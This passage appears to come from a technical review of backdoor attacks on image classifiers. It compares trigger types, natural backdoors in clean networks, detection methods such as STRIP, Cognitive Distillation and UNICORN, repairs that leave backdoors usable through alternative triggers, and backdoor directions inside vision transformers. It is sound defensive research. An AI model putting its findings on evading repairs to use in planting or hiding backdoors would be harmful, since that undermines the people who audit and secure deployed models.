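where δ is a pattern, m gives the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A program adjusts the trigger until the network assigns the altered images to a chosen class, and a penalty rises steeply as the largest value in m approaches a limit. For warps, the program passes the image through an adjustable layer of filters and limits the total change to the pixels. A trigger counted only if it was no stronger than the planted trigger of the same type.

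The table shows the success rates for 20 CIFAR-10 networks. Most searches used 100 images, and the tests used the whole test set. The middle columns show each network's best result over five or six target classes, so they somewhat overstate the typical result.

| Type of trigger | All images to one class, average | Lowest and highest network | One class to another, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89% to 95.54% | 94.52% |
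| Blended pattern | 86.39% | 61.34% to 99.91% | 94.67% |
| Reflection | 79.72% | 60.47% to 91.89% | 83.92% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 68.65% | 39.32% to 86.31% | 73.45% |
| Warping field | 31.50% | 18.90% to 46.38% | 44.50% |

A clean network responds to some blended pattern, but the attacker has to compute that pattern, whereas poisoning lets the attacker choose one beforehand. The 86.39% does not mean that clean networks respond to Hello Kitty, which had no such effect on the unpoisoned networks of Abad and colleagues.

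A natural blended backdoor is closely related to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single computed pattern that fools a network on many images. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but note that universal perturbations have no chosen target class and must be too faint to see. A blend ratio of 0.2 allows much larger changes, which gives the search more freedom.

The warp is the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping backdoors do not exist, because such twists do not occur in the real world. Their search may have been poorly suited to warps, since a layer of filters applies the same weights everywhere and can only roughly imitate shifts that vary across the image. However, the search by Popovic and colleagues, which used actual warping fields, also scored low on clean networks. Poisoning is therefore a likely cause when a network responds strongly to a smooth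 warp, while a strong response to a computed overlay is much weaker evidence of poisoning.

The researchers also searched for triggers that make small changes to an image's Fourier coefficients. These triggers had an average success rate of 89.40% on 20 networks and worked mainly by changing high frequencies. Clean networks are thus already sensitive to changes in the high frequencies, where many planted triggers leave traces.

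Tao and colleagues investigated where natural backdoors come from by computing triggers that worked on three networks at once and testing them on other networks trained on the same data. Most of these triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, even on different architectures. Retraining a network with other settings weakened some of them but did not eliminate them. They therefore attribute natural backdoors mainly to the data set, from which different networks learn similar low-level features. The tests used patches and changes of image style, so the conclusion is less certain for blended patterns and waves.

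### A trigger or a feature

Suppose 5% of the images in a training set show birds behind faint, regular stripes, and no other class has such stripes. An attacker may have added them, or a photographer may have shot through the wire of an aviary. If the pixels and labels are the same in both cases, training produces the same network, so no test of the data or the network can reveal which happened.

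Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger cannot be told apart from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and look for the images that carry it. This assumption suits a blended key that networks learn in the first passes through the data. It suits the clean-label wave on traffic signs less well, because the wave often had to be made stronger at test time to change the networks' predictions.

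Other detection methods also depend on assumptions. STRIP relies on a trigger overriding whatever picture is blended in, but natural triggers often don't. When Tao and colleagues computed natural patch triggers for 20 ImageNet networks, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the triggered images for only three of them. They explain that natural triggers use features the network has learned from ordinary images, which mix with the features of the added picture. Poisoned and clean images also may not separate in latent space, and clustering the activations failed to separate images with natural triggers from clean ones.

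### The smallest part that works

Cognitive Distillation, the method of Huang and colleagues, assumes that a backdoor depends on a simpler pattern than the one a network needs to recognise an object. For an image x, it looks for a mask m that minimises

$$\|f(x)-f(x_m)\|_1 + a\|m\|_1 + b\,\mathrm{TV}(m), \qquad x_m = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot c$$

The first term keeps the network's output close to the original. The second keeps the mask small, and the third, the total variation, discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. The constants a and b set the balance between the terms. The colour c is drawn at random at every step of the search so that the network cannot rely on a particular background.

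The mask reveals the patch when the trigger is a patch, but it leaves only scattered pixels when the trigger is a blended pattern, a wave or a warp. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network uses only the simplest part of a whole-image trigger. When they retrained with the trigger confined to part of each image, the success rates of the blended pattern, the wave and the warp fell little or not at all.

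This shows that part of the trigger is enough, but not that a network trained on the whole trigger ignores the rest. In the simplified calculation for the 2019 wave, the complete pattern shifted a weighted sum of the pixels by about 7.5 standard deviations. A random 40% of the pixels would still shift it by

$$\sqrt{0.4}\times 7.5 \approx 4.7$$

standard deviations. A network that adds up the whole wave could therefore also recognise it from less than half the image, because the wave contains the same evidence many times over.

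The masks are also less sparse than they look. A pixel with a mask value of 0.1 still keeps a tenth of its contrast with the random colour. Huang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.05 when they turned the masks into areas for the retraining test, and about 40% of the pixels passed it, so many pixels may each have contributed a little. A small total mask value is still useful for detection, but it does not prove that the network relies on only a few parts of the image.

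### Rebuilding a trigger from the network

UNICORN, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, starts from a finished network and tries to reconstruct its trigger. Neural Cleanse and similar methods look for one small, fixed pattern in the pixels. UNICORN instead allows the pattern to replace part of a transformed version of the image:

$$T(x)=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

Here φ converts the image into another representation, t is the pattern in that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula describes an ordinary patch or blend. Wang, Mei and colleagues place the blended pattern and the wave in pixel space, and the warp in a feature space. Their search trains two small networks to do the conversions, using ten clean images per class. The pattern may replace at most a tenth of the representation, and the triggered image must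 still resemble the original.

The table shows how often triggers reconstructed by UNICORN, Neural Cleanse and three related methods worked on a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

| Planted trigger | Four pixel-space methods | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 89.47% to 94.57% | 99.61% |
| Blended pattern | 88.24% to 91.74% | 99.74% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 86.93% to 91.32% | 99.17% |
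| Warping field | 61.90% to 64.86% | 99.95% |

The pixel-space methods did worst on the warp, as one would expect, because a warp changes each image differently. Their success with the blended pattern and the wave seems to confirm that a small part of a whole-image trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, but a small pattern that succeeds about 90% of the time could be exploiting a natural weakness instead of the planted one. The natural patch triggers of Tao and colleagues succeeded 88.31% of the time on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 networks, although the searches differ in their settings.

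A comparison with clean networks is therefore needed. Wang, Mei and colleagues ran the searches on 20 clean networks and 20 with a warping backdoor, and classed a network as poisoned if a reconstructed trigger for any class worked more than 90% of the time. UNICORN flagged 18 backdoored networks and one clean one, while Neural Cleanse flagged eight backdoored networks and one clean one. UNICORN's high success on warped networks thus depends largely on the poisoning. The test also covered patches and an image filter, but not the blended pattern or the wave.

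A successful search in the feature space does not show that the attacker used a warp, because the search learns its own conversion and could arrive at a different kind of change. Wang, Mei and colleagues observe that a reconstructed trigger can differ from the planted one and still work, and that backdoors in the pixel space are more specific than the others. They compared the inner activations from planted and reconstructed triggers on an EfficientNet-B0. The cosine similarity was 0.88 for the patch and 0.80 for the warp, where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. The planted and reconstructed triggers therefore have similar effects inside the network, but this similarity does not prove that the shared activations cause the prediction.

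To test the cause directly for the patch, the researchers kept the activations in a ResNet-18 that were most sensitive to the trigger and replaced the others with activations from 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time, so a limited set of activations was enough to control the output. They did not report this test for the blended pattern, the wave or the warp.

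There is indirect evidence for these three. UNICORN requires its reconstructed trigger to work through about a tenth of the activations at one layer, whatever image supplies the rest. Without this requirement, the success rate on the EfficientNet-B0 fell from 97.89% to 64.64% for the blended pattern, from 95.99% to 68.78% for the wave and from 85.93% to 58.82% for the warp. An extra requirement would normally make a search harder, so this one seems to have steered the search towards something that poisoning had planted.

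### After the known trigger stops working

If many patterns can activate the same backdoor, removing the response to one of them may not be enough. Abad and colleagues tested this with the search described earlier, which computes a separate change for every image. They first measured how the planted trigger shifts the network's last set of features before the final layer:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

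The two averages μ come from triggered and clean versions of the same images. If φ(x) now stands for the features of image x and t for the target class, the search maximises

$$\log p_t(x) + \beta\,\langle\varphi(x), d\rangle$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class, and the second rewards features that point in the direction of the planted trigger. The constant β weights the second term.

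They then used two methods to repair ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and repeated the search. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and Neural Attention Distillation trains it to imitate the attention maps of a clean network. The table gives success rates for the planted trigger and the computed alternatives.

| Planted trigger | Planted, before repair | Alternatives, before repair | Planted, after BAN | Alternatives, after BAN | Planted, after distillation | Alternatives, after distillation |
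|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.30% | 99.78% | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended pattern | 83.98% | 99.53% | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warping field | 60.29% | 100.0% | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |

Both repairs reduced the planted triggers' success rate to about chance, but the alternative triggers still worked most of the time. Abad and colleagues give a figure of more than 90% in their introduction, but none of their results for these two repairs is that high. They conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but left the backdoor in the network's features.

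However, the search may still mostly produce ordinary adversarial examples. Before repair, the warp worked on only 60.29% of images, but the search succeeded on every image. A standard targeted attack, which ignores the direction d, reached at least 99% on the same three backdoors when it could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. The success rate of such a search on networks without a backdoor is missing. If it were also close to 100%, we could learn little from the alternatives about what poisoning had stored.

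Abad and colleagues use the direction d to address this objection. Their alternatives shift the features further along d than a standard attack does, so they should be using the backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness. But a trigger moves images into the target class, so d probably contains much of what the network normally uses to recognise that class. Alignment with d therefore cannot show whether an alternative uses the backdoor or these ordinary class features. Comparing d with the average shift from clean images of other classes to clean images of the target class would help to distinguish them.

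The paper does contain one intervention on the features. For 100 images and a patch backdoor, the researchers moved the features of each clean image along d without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the shift that the trigger itself causes, and to nearly 100% after the full shift. This confirms that d is sufficient to produce the prediction. The test is not very demanding, though, because only a linear layer follows. If W holds that layer's weights, moving the features by a distance s changes the class scores by

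$$W(\varphi(x)+s\,d)-W\varphi(x)=s\,Wd$$

The change is the same for every image, and the researchers had found that Wd strongly favours the target class.

Untargeted adversarial attacks rarely moved images into the backdoor's target class. On the CIFAR-10 network with the warping backdoor, only 1.03% of the altered images ended up in that class, whereas an even spread over the nine wrong classes would have put about 11% there. Abad and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor region exists but is not close to most images.

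They also trained networks to classify the alternatives correctly, but this hardly helped. On a ResNet-18 with the blended backdoor, the alternatives used in this training still succeeded on 95.73% of CIFAR-10 images, and new ones on 95.13%. The researchers believe the search finds another route through the same region whenever training blocks one. But each alternative is specific to one image, so there may have been no common pattern to unlearn. Brief training on such images would probably not make a network robust to adversarial examples in general.

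### One direction in a vision transformer

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) intervened at earlier stages of the computation in backdoored ViT-B/16 networks from BackdoorBench, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The triggers included patches, a blended Hello Kitty image and the warp, but not the wave or reflections.

The transformer represents each square of the image by a vector, called a token. An additional class token collects information from the others, and the network bases its prediction on it. Each of the 12 blocks reads all the tokens and adds its results to them. The researchers averaged the difference that the trigger makes at each layer l:

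$$r^l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(T(x_i)^l-x_i^l\right)$$

where x^l stands for the activations of image x at that layer. They computed one version for the class token and one for all tokens together.

Their first intervention added this vector to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images. They restricted the averages to 33 networks in which the planted trigger worked at least 90% of the time. Adding the all-token vector at one layer sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, compared with 97.7% for the trigger itself. Subtracting it restored the correct class for 53.8% of triggered images. Changing only the class token sent 67.6% of clean images to the target class and restored the correct class for 21.3% of triggered images.

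The second intervention removed the direction permanently. Let r̂ be the direction from the most representative layer, scaled to length 1. Every set of weights W that writes to the tokens becomes

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W$$

The network can then no longer add anything along r̂. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a block would have added (5, 10) to a token, the part along r̂ has length 11. Subtracting 11 times r̂ leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to r̂.

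| Data set | Networks | Trigger success, before and after | Triggered images classified correctly, after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% → 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% → 70.4% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a backdoor depends on a particular internal feature, because removing the feature stops the planted trigger from working. The trigger would also stop working if the network could no longer predict the target class at all. Clean accuracy rules this out on CIFAR-10, where it fell by 1.5 percentage points instead of the roughly ten expected from losing a whole class. On the other data sets, a single class is too small a share of the test images for clean accuracy to rule it out.

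The blended pattern on CIFAR-100 was the only exception. The success rates of all the other triggers fell below 5%, so the average of 15.9% implies that the blended backdoors still worked more than half the time on average. Karayalçin and colleagues point out elsewhere that a blended picture looks different in every square, so the network has to detect different details in different places. If it never fully combined these details into one feature, removing a single direction would leave part of the backdoor intact. That would not explain why the same kind of trigger stopped working on CIFAR-10.

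The families also differ in where the trigger's effect appears. For patches and the blended pattern, adding the all-token vector works from the earliest layers, since the trigger changes the same places in the same way every time. For the warp, a fixed vector works less well in the early layers because the warp's effect on the pixels depends on the image. But the warp reaches the class token earlier than the fixed triggers. The researchers suggest that the network can detect the warp's small disturbances in each square separately, whereas fixed triggers require detectors for particular positions. They found a similar difference between a patch and the warp in two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S. Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average over all its tokens instead.

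The early response to the warp is consistent with the evidence that networks learn local traces of interpolation, because each square covers too little of the original CIFAR-10 image to show how the whole image bends. But the tokens exchange information in every block, so an early response does not prove that each square was enough by itself.

The same paper's evidence on adversarial examples is only correlational. The researchers altered clean CIFAR-100 images by up to 8 levels per pixel, without choosing a target class. With the blended backdoor, 0.2% of the images went to the backdoor's target class, less than the 1% expected from an even spread across classes. With the warp, 1.9% to 4.1% did, depending on the poisoning rate. In the networks with the warp backdoor, the images that reached the target class had also shifted more in the backdoor direction in the middle layers. Small pixel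 changes may therefore imitate the effects of a warp more easily than those of a visible picture such as Hello Kitty. Confirming this would require removing the direction and checking whether these adversarial examples stop working.

When the researchers started from triggered images instead, the alterations returned 22% to 25% of blended images and 25% to 29% of warped ones to their original class. In later layers, the shift pointed strongly against the backdoor direction, even when the image ended up in another wrong class. Karayalçin and colleagues interpret this as the attack reversing the backdoor feature. But near the output, any change that moves an image out of the target class is likely to point against that direction, whether or not it affects how the network represents the trigger.

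Finally, they looked for backdoors in the weights alone, without any images. For each class, the method counts how many of the weights in the early layers align strongly with the weights that produce that class's final score:

$$s_i=\sum_{l}\mathbb{1}\left[\,|c_i^{\top}W|_l>\tau\,\right]$$

where c_i holds the final weights for class i, the sum runs over the entries for the chosen early layers, and τ is a threshold. A class with a far higher count than the others is probably a backdoor's target. This worked well for the warp, but failed for a patch-based attack. The warp seems to create a direct connection from the early layers to the target class, whereas the patch leaves no such sign. Detectors that look for unusual attention between tokens have the opposite weakness, because they work well only for patches.
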